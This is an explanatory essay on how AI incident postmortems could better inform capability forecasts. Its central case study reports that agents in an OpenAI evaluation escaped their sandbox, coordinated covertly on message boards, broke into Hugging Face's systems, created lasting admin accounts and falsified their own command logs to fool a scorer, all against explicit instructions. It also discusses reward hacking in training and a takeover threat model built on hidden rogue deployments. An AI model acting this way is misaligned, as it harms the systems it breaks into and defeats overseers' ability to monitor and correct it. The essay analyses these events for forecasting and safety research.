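# What an AI incident retrospective must contain to inform capability forecasts

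## Incident reports and capability forecasts: the basic ideas

An AI incident is an event in which the use or behaviour of an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Afterwards someone, usually at the company that built or ran the system, writes an account of what happened and why. Software engineers call this account a retrospective or postmortem, and they write it mainly to prevent the same thing from happening again. Forecasters read it to learn what AI systems can do now and how quickly that is changing, but a retrospective that meets the engineers' needs often lacks the information forecasters need.

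### Agents, runs and transcripts

Many of the incidents that interest forecasters involve agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. A language model alone takes in text and returns text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools (such as a command line or a web browser), a memory, standing instructions and sometimes helper agents. The model writes its next action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model stops or its budget runs out.

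A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The transcript of a run records the model's reasoning, its actions and their results. Most commercial systems have safeguards, meaning filters, monitors and limits that stop a model from acting or answering in certain ways. Developers sometimes switch these off for a test, so a model may carry out a request during testing but refuse the same request in a commercial system.

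Suppose a company asks an agent to update an old program. The agent reads the files, changes some of them, tests the program, finds that it crashes and tries again. After forty steps, which together make up one run, it reports that it has finished. If the agent deleted the customer records along the way, the company has had an incident, and the transcript of the run is the best evidence of how it happened. If the agent tried to delete them and a permission setting blocked it, that is also an incident, because the agent nearly caused harm.

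Outsiders sometimes examine an incident as well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how the agents behaved in the July 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

A family comes home to find that the dog has eaten the roast. This required three separate things: capability, propensity and opportunity. Capability is what the dog can do when it tries, and it can reach the kitchen counter. Propensity is how often it tries when it has the chance, and this time it went for the food. The dog had the opportunity because somebody left the roast on the counter and went out.

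The empty plate is evidence about all three. It proves that the dog can reach the counter, suggests that the dog is not as well trained as the family thought, and reveals something about the family's habits. A family whose roast has never disappeared knows much less, because their dog may be too short or too obedient, or they may keep the kitchen door shut.

AI incidents have the same structure, and a rough formula makes it explicit:

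expected successes = opportunities × propensity × capability

Here propensity is the share of opportunities in which the system makes an attempt, and capability is the share of attempts that succeed under the conditions in question. Suppose an agent has 10,000 chances in a year to get around a restriction, tries in 1% of them, and succeeds in 10% of its attempts. The expected number of successes is ten. If there are twenty the next year, the agent may have become twice as good at getting around the restriction, but customers may also have given it twice as many jobs, or a change in its training may have made it twice as likely to try. Only the first would be a change in capability, but the incident count is the same in all three cases.

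In practice, the factors are not independent. People tend to give more access to an agent that works well, so opportunity probably grows with capability, and a rise in incidents then reflects growth in both.

If an agent did something once, without a person doing the hard part for it, it can do that thing under those conditions. One success therefore establishes a minimum level of capability, but not how often the agent would succeed. A year with few or no reported incidents does not establish an upper limit on what agents can do.

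A capability test avoids this problem by fixing two of the factors. The testers give the agent the opportunity in every run and tell it to try, which brings opportunity and propensity as close to one as they can get them. The remaining differences between models are mostly differences in capability, so capability forecasters have relied far more on tests than on incidents.

### How forecasters measure capability

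A capability forecast gives probabilities for what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, according to a stated measure. The measure generally comes from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. "AI will soon be much better at programming" is not a capability forecast, because it has no date or measure by which anyone could judge it right or wrong.

The simplest forecasting method is to plot models' scores against their release dates and extend the line. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes an index of general capability that can be used this way. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scores about 147 on it, and the company's GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, scores about 159. The index ranks models and shows that the best ones keep improving, but no one can translate the twelve-point gain directly into work that the later model can do and the earlier one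 could not.

METR's time horizon is meant to express AI capability in a unit that people understand. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates it.

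First, METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. Then METR puts the model in a scaffold, tries out the set-up on a small group of practice tasks, and launches six independent runs on each task of the main set, around a thousand runs in all. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got the score without doing the work, and rescore them. Finally METR fits a curve to the results. In its basic form the curve is

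P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% chance on tasks of just under seven hours.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent works on it. When an agent can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Even a good estimate of the horizon therefore doesn't establish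 whether a model can do the particular task involved in an incident.

In its first version, the measure showed horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or slightly more than tripling each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year. It also reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025.

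METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing seems more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The human times are least certain for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the others.

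Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans need. In the refit, difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. A forecaster who treats every doubling of task length as an equal step will therefore misjudge some of them.

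The widest disagreement is about ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR calls them much "cleaner" than real jobs. The November update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 came out as "borderline above the bar". This account comes from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

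Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These multiples would be unreliable as a conversion rate because the tasks and scoring methods were very different. The direction of the gap is less doubtful, because METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse again when a person grades the whole result instead of a program checking it.

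For example, on January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The best model then stood at about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because growth might recently have sped up. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40, which means she gave a 60% chance to a result between the two. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. She added that the 12-hour estimate was very noisy, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's 27 hours is close to her original median, though METR obtained it on different tasks. Readers can compare her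 forecast with these results because she wrote down the numbers and the date.

### What incidents add, and what they lack

Real work is messier than benchmarks, and an incident provides at least a sample of those messier conditions. The agent faced a real target, such as a company's network with old settings and missing documentation, and nobody had simplified the problem to make it self-contained and solvable. Real defenders may also have noticed odd activity and reacted to it, whereas most benchmark tasks stay the same while the agent works on them.

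Incidents can also involve goals that nobody designed. A benchmark measures only the abilities that somebody thought to test, but in an incident the agent may do something that was on no one's list. A reason to build a new test may be the most useful thing a forecaster gets from an incident. Incidents also have no top score, because the world does not run out of hard tasks as a benchmark can. Until METR added harder tasks, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its task set had too few tasks that could tell the best models apart.

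Another reason to look beyond tests is that models have begun to recognise them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Incidents provide much of that evidence, so it would be a waste to write them up in a form that forecasters cannot use.

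An incident is a poor experiment because it happens only once, with one version of a model, in one scaffold, under one set of permissions and safeguards. By the time the retrospective appears, the company has usually, and rightly, changed several of these. Nobody can then put next year's model through the same event and compare the results, so incidents do not form a trend as benchmark scores do. No one has timed skilled people doing the same task either, so the writer has to judge its difficulty by impression.

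The other major gap is the number of attempts. If an agent succeeds in one of METR's six runs on a task, its success rate on that task is about 17%. A retrospective typically describes the run that went wrong, and that description would be the same whether the run was one of six similar runs (a rate of about 17%) or one of 6,000 (under 0.02%).

### The two readers of a retrospective

The difference between six runs and 6,000 may hardly matter to the engineer, who wants to know what to change so that the incident cannot happen again. The problem is often a permission that was too broad or an alarm that did not go off. Once somebody has fixed it, the document has served the engineer's purpose, even if it never mentions the model's name.

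Forecasters want to be calibrated, which means, for example, that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. To decide how far an incident should move a forecast, they ask how much more likely it was if AI systems have the capability being forecast than if they do not. If an agent succeeded because someone had left a password in its instructions, the incident was likely either way, and the forecast should stay about where it was. The forecast should move a lot if the agent got past several barriers that had stopped every earlier model.

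After the agent deletes the customer records, the engineer needs to know why it had permission to delete anything, while the forecaster needs to know which model the agent used and how many other runs that month did not delete the records.

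## One incident, several reports: OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Over the next six weeks, the two companies and a team of outside investigators gave six main accounts of the incident. The accounts differ on details a forecaster would want, including which model did most of the work, how many agents took part and what they were trying to achieve. Much of the difference comes from what each writer could see at the time.

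### The incident in outline

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag, and submit it as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work, to measure the most its models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but all of them could reach one shared service for installing software packages.

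On July 8, agents began leaving messages for one another on that service. They also got through it to the internet by using a zero-day, a flaw the service's maker did not know about. On July 10, one agent found working, publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the others. The next day, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrative access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed as one system. Hugging Face locked them out on July 13.

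By then, according to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody had told them to do this, and nobody at OpenAI knew about it. On July 19, other activity in OpenAI's network set off an alarm, and the company's investigators connected it to Hugging Face a day later.

### The accounts in order of publication

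When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it did not know who had attacked it. From a log of more than 17,000 events, the company concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. A forecaster could conclude that agents were now able to get through a real company's defences in many steps, but not which model the agents used. Hugging Face considered two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Neither turned out to be right. If the model had been open-weight, anyone with enough hardware would already have had the capability, whereas if it was unreleased, the public might not have it for months. Hugging Face also could not tell whether a person had chosen the company as the target.

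OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on what the company called "an even more capable pre-release model", both with reduced refusals, as part of an internal test. Readers could conclude from this that no human had picked the target, and that OpenAI's best models could find unknown flaws and use several of them in sequence. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that some AI safety experts inferred that the models had reached "critical" cyber capability, the top level on OpenAI's risk scale.

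The phrase "pre-release model" was misleading because it suggested that customers would soon have the same model. A week later, OpenAI corrected it, saying the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. In August, it added that the prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and that OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents. These details make the incident weaker evidence about the next product and stronger evidence about how much training can change what a model of a given size does.

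Hugging Face published its technical timeline in late July. In the summary, reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. It referred to "the agent" in the singular and inferred that the agent wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. A forecaster could calculate a pace of roughly 160 actions an hour for four and a half days and naturally conclude that one agent had pursued one plan throughout. That would have been startling evidence about how long agents can keep working toward one goal.

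In fact, about 700 agents shared the work. The log averages about 25 actions per agent, although Hugging Face recovered only part of what they did. The company reconstructed the attack from its own logs and from records on an outside machine that the agents used as a relay. This was good evidence of what the attackers did to its systems, but much weaker evidence of how many attackers there were.

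Two OpenAI speakers, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, corrected the earlier account on August 5 at Black Hat, a security conference. They described an internal "message board" through which the agents had coordinated (SC Media, 2026). *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had been working together for months. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) describes an earlier break-in within OpenAI's own network. In early July, it reports, agents overloaded the package service and caused an outage. OpenAI erased the messages, fixed the flaw by July 6 and thought the problem was over, but two days later the agents had a new message board.

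After the talk, a forecaster had to treat July's successful attack as the result of a series of attempts by a group of agents. Agents had been getting around the same barriers since May. METR's time horizon, by contrast, describes what a model can do in a run of its own. It was still unclear how big the group was, and how many agents had the chance to join and did not.

Two long reports appeared on August 26. OpenAI's 37-page report covered the whole period from May to the clean-up. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). This 91-page report dealt mainly with the agents' behaviour from July 7 to July 13 and drew on about 1,300 transcripts, with some gaps. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents used the main message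 board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files on it in under a week. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers ran on the unreleased prototype and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

With these figures, a forecaster could finally calculate rates. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of them used the main message board and no more than 3.5% attacked Hugging Face. But of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. A forecaster needs both rates, because the 3.5% alone would make the agents seem well behaved, and the 90% alone would suggest that almost any agent would join an attack.

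| Question | July 16 | By the end of July | By August 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model? | Unknown | GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release model", later corrected to a research prototype | About 95% of attacking agents ran on the prototype, about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| How many agents? | A "swarm", with no number | "The agent" | About 1,200 on the message board, about 700 in the attack |
| What was the aim? | Unknown | To steal the benchmark's solutions | Mainly to learn how the benchmark was scored |
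| What did people do? | Unknown | Set up the test, but did not direct the attack | The same; some staff had also seen warning signs since May |
| When did it begin? | "Earlier this week" (when it was detected) | July 9 | Message boards in May, this attack on July 8 |
| How many agents had the chance? | Not given | Not given | Tens of thousands launched, 533 on the board when the attack began |

At the end of August, it was still unknown how far the attack would have got with ten agents, or one. Wijk and colleagues thought the group had reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran, but they had not tested this. OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues supplied some of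 the missing detail. The instructions told each agent to use only the intended flaw and warned that it would fail if it did anything else, so the agents were acting against clear orders.

### Five things Cotra had wrong

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, later listed five things she had got wrong before she saw OpenAI's data. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* goes through her list. She studies this kind of risk professionally, so other readers of the early accounts probably did no better. Each mistake corresponds to information those accounts lacked.

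The early accounts gave neither the number of agents nor how they were related, and a forecaster needs both. Cotra knew that more than one model was involved, but she assumed that a few agents had got out separately or that one agent had started several helpers. In fact, OpenAI had started 1,200 agents separately, for different tasks, and they ended up in the same place. That suggests something systematic about the model or the test, whereas one agent with helpers would be a single run that went wrong.

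She had also seen reports that agents were "leaving notes" for each other, which she thought might be a garbled description of the summaries an agent writes for itself when it runs out of room in its memory. The missing information was a list of everything the agents shared, including things OpenAI did not know could carry messages. The board let work continue after the agent that began it had stopped. When the agent that had started the board was running low on budget, it handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a far larger budget. The new agent became a manager and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Other agents delegated parts of that work further.

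Cotra changed her mind most about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. They mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Like nearly everyone else, she had thought they were trying to steal the answers, but they already had them. In an interview with Dwarkesh, *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, she explained that within an hour of the board's creation, one agent had proposed a way to work out the flag for any task. Within four hours, another had confirmed that it worked. But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so they would have passed if they had just submitted the flags.

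Nobody could have discovered this without the agents' written reasoning, which none of the July accounts included at any length. The finding changes what the incident shows about capability. The agents were very good at getting into other people's systems but bad at finding out what their own test required, and they spent days on a problem that did not exist. A forecaster would count the attack as a success if the aim had been to steal answers, but it failed at the agents' real aim, because Wijk and colleagues found no sign that they ever learned how to fool the scorer.

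What Cotra calls altruism also surprised her. Some of the group's experiments could end the run of the agent that carried them out, and agents volunteered for them. People have argued since about whether this was a sacrifice at all. Most of the volunteers had little budget left, or had already seen a flag obtained by cheating and therefore expected to fail. One agent with a large budget left agreed to take part after reasoning that its own prospects "may be already near zero". Another, which had come up with this type of experiment, backed out when its own turn came. The evidence that agents cooperated is strong, but the evidence that they gave up something they valued is much weaker. To judge this, a reader needs to know how each run ended and what the agent expected to lose by taking the risk. (The agents did lose something, since the scorer would have accepted the flags they already had.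 They just did not know it.)

Her last mistake was not expecting agents to make serious efforts to falsify the logs of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. These cases were small tests aimed at the automatic scorer, not at people. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two reports may refer to different logs, but OpenAI had supplied the transcripts in which the investigators found false entries. An account of an incident like this should explain which records the agents could change and how the writer checked them, because otherwise the forecaster has to take every other field on trust.

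### Two readings of the same facts

In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to several unusual conditions occurring together and calls the incident an outlier.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly fifty times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI had also trained the prototype not to give up, and had given some agents budgets far larger than its customers can buy. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and find the board.

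Training had also taught the model some unwanted behaviour. OpenAI reviewed old training runs and found that models had sometimes earned a reward by breaking into parts of the system they were supposed to leave alone. The reward reinforced this behaviour, which became more frequent as training went on. Serious cases of unauthorized communication also became more common. The prototype had trained during the weeks when the first message board existed, so when its agents set up another one in July, they probably did not come up with the idea from scratch.

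OpenAI supports this reading with a test, built after the incident, that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rate can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's scaffold and standing instructions. The same model would have the same skills in both conditions, so nearly all of the difference must come from propensity. Some agents also refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

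OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and has put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the company wrongly regards the problem as "mostly prosaic" and that the technical report contains almost none of the models' own reasoning. For a forecaster, the second objection is more serious. The technical report still describes the agents as looking for solutions online, although the company's summary, published the same day, acknowledges that most of them already had the flag.

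Cotra draws a more alarming conclusion. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, she wrote, the incident feels like it is "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Earlier cases typically involved one agent that edited a test or opened an answer file, whereas here a large group of agents worked for days on shared projects and tried to hide the evidence. She argues that another jump of that size could lead agents to try to maintain a rogue deployment, meaning copies of an AI that keep running inside a company without its knowledge or control. She expects that the best agents will likely be *capable* of establishing one within six months, by about the end of February 2027. She considers it plausible that such a deployment could then bring in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and eventually control the company, but she gives no date for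 this.

Cotra's "more than 50% of the way" is an impression of distance with no defined scale, so nobody will be able to judge it right or wrong. It does not mean that she gives takeover a 50% chance. The six-month claim is much closer to a capability forecast because it specifies an ability and a date. It still lacks a probability, which her January forecast of time horizons had, and an agreed way to tell whether agents have the ability if none of them uses it.

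The two readings are partly compatible, since ordinary causes can produce dangerous behaviour and OpenAI itself expects models to become more capable. They differ on what will happen once a company has repaired its tasks and tightened its safeguards. If OpenAI's explanation is complete, agents with solvable tasks and permission to give up should rarely look for a way out, even when they are much more capable than the prototype. If Cotra is right to worry about the trend, agents will keep forming groups and pursuing their own aims even when nobody has given them an impossible task.

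Some evidence already suggests that impossible tasks don't fully explain the incident. Cotra told Dwarkesh that a small minority of the agents on the board had solvable tasks. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package service. During its cleanup the next day, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Those accounts gave lasting access to the system, which is a step towards a rogue deployment, but they were not copies of a model running in secret. In September, Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI agents had carried out an undisclosed attack in May on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Each additional case like these makes it harder to treat the July incident as an outlier.

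The most direct way to distinguish between the readings would be to rerun the evaluation in better isolation, removing the supposed causes one at a time. One version would contain only tasks that some model has solved. Another would tell the agents truthfully that the scorer checks only the flag. If these agents submit their flags and stop, they were pursuing the score, as OpenAI thinks. If they keep breaking into systems to benefit the group, OpenAI's explanation is incomplete.

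A comparison between models would also help, but the reports do not give the number of agents that OpenAI launched on each. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not have the prototype's special training, accounts for about a tenth of the transcripts that investigators selected for mentioning the board and about a twentieth of the attackers. Its small share of the attackers could reflect a lower propensity to attack or fewer launches. The prototype was about nine times as likely as Sol to reach the board if OpenAI launched equal numbers of agents on each, but about equally likely if it launched ten times as many on the prototype.

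Both reports found that the agents' tampering was aimed at an automatic scorer, with little or no sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers. A rogue deployment would have to stay hidden from people, so evidence that agents conceal things from staff when no score is at stake would strongly support Cotra's view. So would signs that they are willing to do more serious harm than they did in July. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would do more serious harm, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it belongs to a wider pattern, because these questions were outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

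None of this would settle whether agents have the ability that Cotra expects by February. To settle that, someone would have to tell agents to set up a hidden deployment in a sealed copy of a company's network, while a security team that knows the network well tries to find it.

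## What existing postmortem templates and reporting schemes record

The six accounts of the July incident are hard to compare partly because their writers did not use a common template. Software engineers have standard templates for postmortems, security researchers have a shared vocabulary for break-ins, and researchers and governments have more recently designed reporting schemes for AI. Each covers some of what a forecaster needs, usually for another purpose.

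### Google's template

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep the company's services running, write postmortems on a standard template. Google's *Example Postmortem* fills in this template for an invented outage, in which the discovery of a lost Shakespeare sonnet prompts so many searches that Google's Shakespeare search engine goes down for 66 minutes.

The document opens with a short summary and the impact, here an estimated 1.21 billion lost queries and no lost revenue. It then gives the root causes and the trigger. A root cause is a weakness that made the outage possible. In the example, a bug used up some of a server's resources whenever somebody searched for a word that was not in Shakespeare's works. The bug normally did so little harm that nobody noticed it. The trigger is the event that set off the outage, in this case the flood of searches for a new word in the sonnet.

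The engineers then record how they ended the outage and how they detected it. They list action items, each with an owner and a type such as "prevent" or "mitigate". Under lessons learned, they write what went well, what went wrong and where they got lucky. They then give an almost minute-by-minute timeline of the outage, including who did what, and end with links to graphs and logs.

The trigger may be the most useful of these fields to a forecaster. Suppose a company's agents have had overly broad permissions for a year without trouble, and a week after the company switches to a new model, an agent deletes the customer records. The root cause is the broad permissions, and correcting them will prevent a repeat. The trigger is the new model, which may be able to do something the old one could not, or may try things the old one did not. Writing "model upgrade" in the trigger field is enough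 for an engineer, but a forecaster would also want the names of both models and the number of runs the old one completed without deleting anything.

Google's teams all separate triggers from root causes, so the company can count each of them, which would be much harder with free-form postmortems. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. New versions of programs triggered 37% of the outages, configuration changes 31%, and hardware 2%. Faulty software was the most common type of root cause, at about 41%.

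The template also meets engineers' needs. A second Google chapter on the subject, *Postmortem Culture*, discusses a real incident in which faulty automation erased the disks of a whole class of servers worldwide within minutes. A similar failure three years later did much less damage because the engineers had carried out the action items from the first postmortem. The chapter compares a good write-up of the incident with a bad one, which came out four months late and gave no figures except the duration. Google advises its writers that a well-informed estimate is better than no data, and this applies equally to an AI company that does not know exactly how many agents took part in an incident.

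### Blame, luck and near misses

Google requires its postmortems to be blameless. *Postmortem Culture*, the company's first chapter on the subject, explains that the writer assumes everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. The reason is mostly practical, since people who expect punishment hide problems, and the company then can't fix them. The practice began in healthcare and aviation, where mistakes can be fatal.

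This rule needs care when a participant is an AI agent. Google tells writers to focus on systems and processes because nobody can "fix" people, but a company can change its model. A forecaster also wants to know exactly what the model did and what people did for it. A writer can record both without blaming anyone by giving people's roles instead of their names. "A reviewer approved the agent's plan without opening the files" is blameless as long as the postmortem also explains why reviewers were not opening files.

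The field for luck is meant to capture near misses. In the Shakespeare example, the team was lucky that a mailing list had a copy of the sonnet and that the server logs pointed to the bug. Without that luck, the outage would probably have lasted longer, and the next one might. Engineers write up near misses because they reveal the same weaknesses as accidents, with much less damage. Near misses also show forecasters what an agent can do. If an agent gets past three barriers before a fourth stops it, it has shown that it can get past three, even though there is no harm to report.

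Google's teams set criteria in advance for when to write a postmortem. Common ones are a visible outage beyond a certain length, any data loss, intervention by an engineer, a slow recovery, or a monitoring failure. Because these are all signs of trouble, an agent that did something unexpectedly skilful but harmless would meet none of them, and forecasters would probably never hear about it. Google also lets anyone with a stake in an event request a postmortem, and an AI company could add "an agent did something we thought it could not do" to its own criteria.

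### Anthropic's three bugs

In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem of three bugs that had been making its Claude models' answers worse, on and off, since early August. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. In the worst hour, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

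This was a good postmortem by engineering standards. Anthropic describes it as an explanation of what happened, why the fix took time and what the company is changing. Anthropic traced each bug to its cause and admitted that its own checks had missed the problems for too long. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows AI closely, was glad to see so much detail. The company's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that Anthropic was still adding to the list of affected models on September 12, five days before it closed the incident.

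A forecaster learns almost nothing from it about what Claude can do. The model had not changed. The bugs were in the machinery that runs it and delivers its answers, so Claude might have failed a task in late August that it would have completed on a healthy server. The postmortem is more useful as a warning about other evidence, because anyone who tested Claude during those weeks may have underestimated it. At the worst hour's rate, a run of forty requests would have had less than one chance in a thousand of avoiding the bugs altogether, if they struck at random. (They may well have been clustered, which would have spared some runs and ruined others.)

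Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, came closer to what forecasters need. It traced complaints about the company's programming agent to three changes. Anthropic had lowered the default "effort" setting, which controls how long the model reasons. Once a session had been idle for more than an hour, a bug made the agent keep losing its earlier reasoning. A new standing instruction to keep answers short had also lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. All three were changes to settings or the scaffold, so readers could see how much a given model's performance depends on things other than the model.

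The April postmortem also contains one fact about capability. Several human and automated code reviews had missed the memory bug. Anthropic later gave its automatic reviewer the faulty code and the other code needed to understand it. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but not when it used the older Opus 4.6. Incidents rarely provide a comparison of two models on the same real task, but Anthropic did not report how many times each model tried. If each tried once, the result is weak evidence, because two equally good models that each had a 50% chance of finding the bug would produce this result one time in four.

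### VERIS and the counting of breaches

The Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS) is for recording incidents in a form that people can count, unlike Google's template, which produces documents for people to read. Verizon uses VERIS for a yearly study of security breaches. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the four main parts of a VERIS record identify whose actions affected an asset (actor), what those actions were (action), which asset was affected (asset) and how it was affected (attribute).

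Suppose a criminal gang uses a stolen password to copy a customer database. The actor is external, the action is hacking, the asset is the database, and the attribute is confidentiality, because outsiders have seen the data. Coders choose each answer from a fixed list and can then add detail, such as the use of stolen credentials. Two people working independently should therefore code the same break-in in roughly the same way.

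This makes large counts possible. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* combined data from almost a hundred contributors on more than 31,000 incidents. Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches and by abusing credentials, previously the more common method, in 13%. A security team can use a finding like that to decide what to fix first, even though the team knows very little about any single case.

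VERIS accommodates missing information well. According to its introductory guide, the simplest possible record contains a year, an ID number and confirmation that the incident happened, with "unknown" entered for actor, action, asset and attribute. The incident is still counted, and readers can see how much is missing. Hugging Face could have filed a record on July 16 listing an external attacker of unknown identity, and replaced "unknown" five days later.

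VERIS would be less helpful for forecasting AI capabilities. Verizon's examples of actors are people, such as a criminal or an employee who leaves documents on a plane, so an agent that attacks a company without anyone's instructions doesn't fit easily. VERIS also doesn't record the order of events, though Verizon is considering this for version 2.0. Two records could therefore contain the same actions even if one agent completed them without interruption and the other needed a person to restart it after every step.

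Verizon's 2026 report includes a rough measure of novelty, although it is not a VERIS field. The report looks at the techniques in malware that attackers developed with AI and counts how many known malicious programs already used them. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Attackers were apparently using AI mainly to do what others had done before, at least in the period the report covers, which ended in October 2025. AI has improved a great deal since then, but anyone could repeat the count with newer cases.

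### Schemes designed for AI

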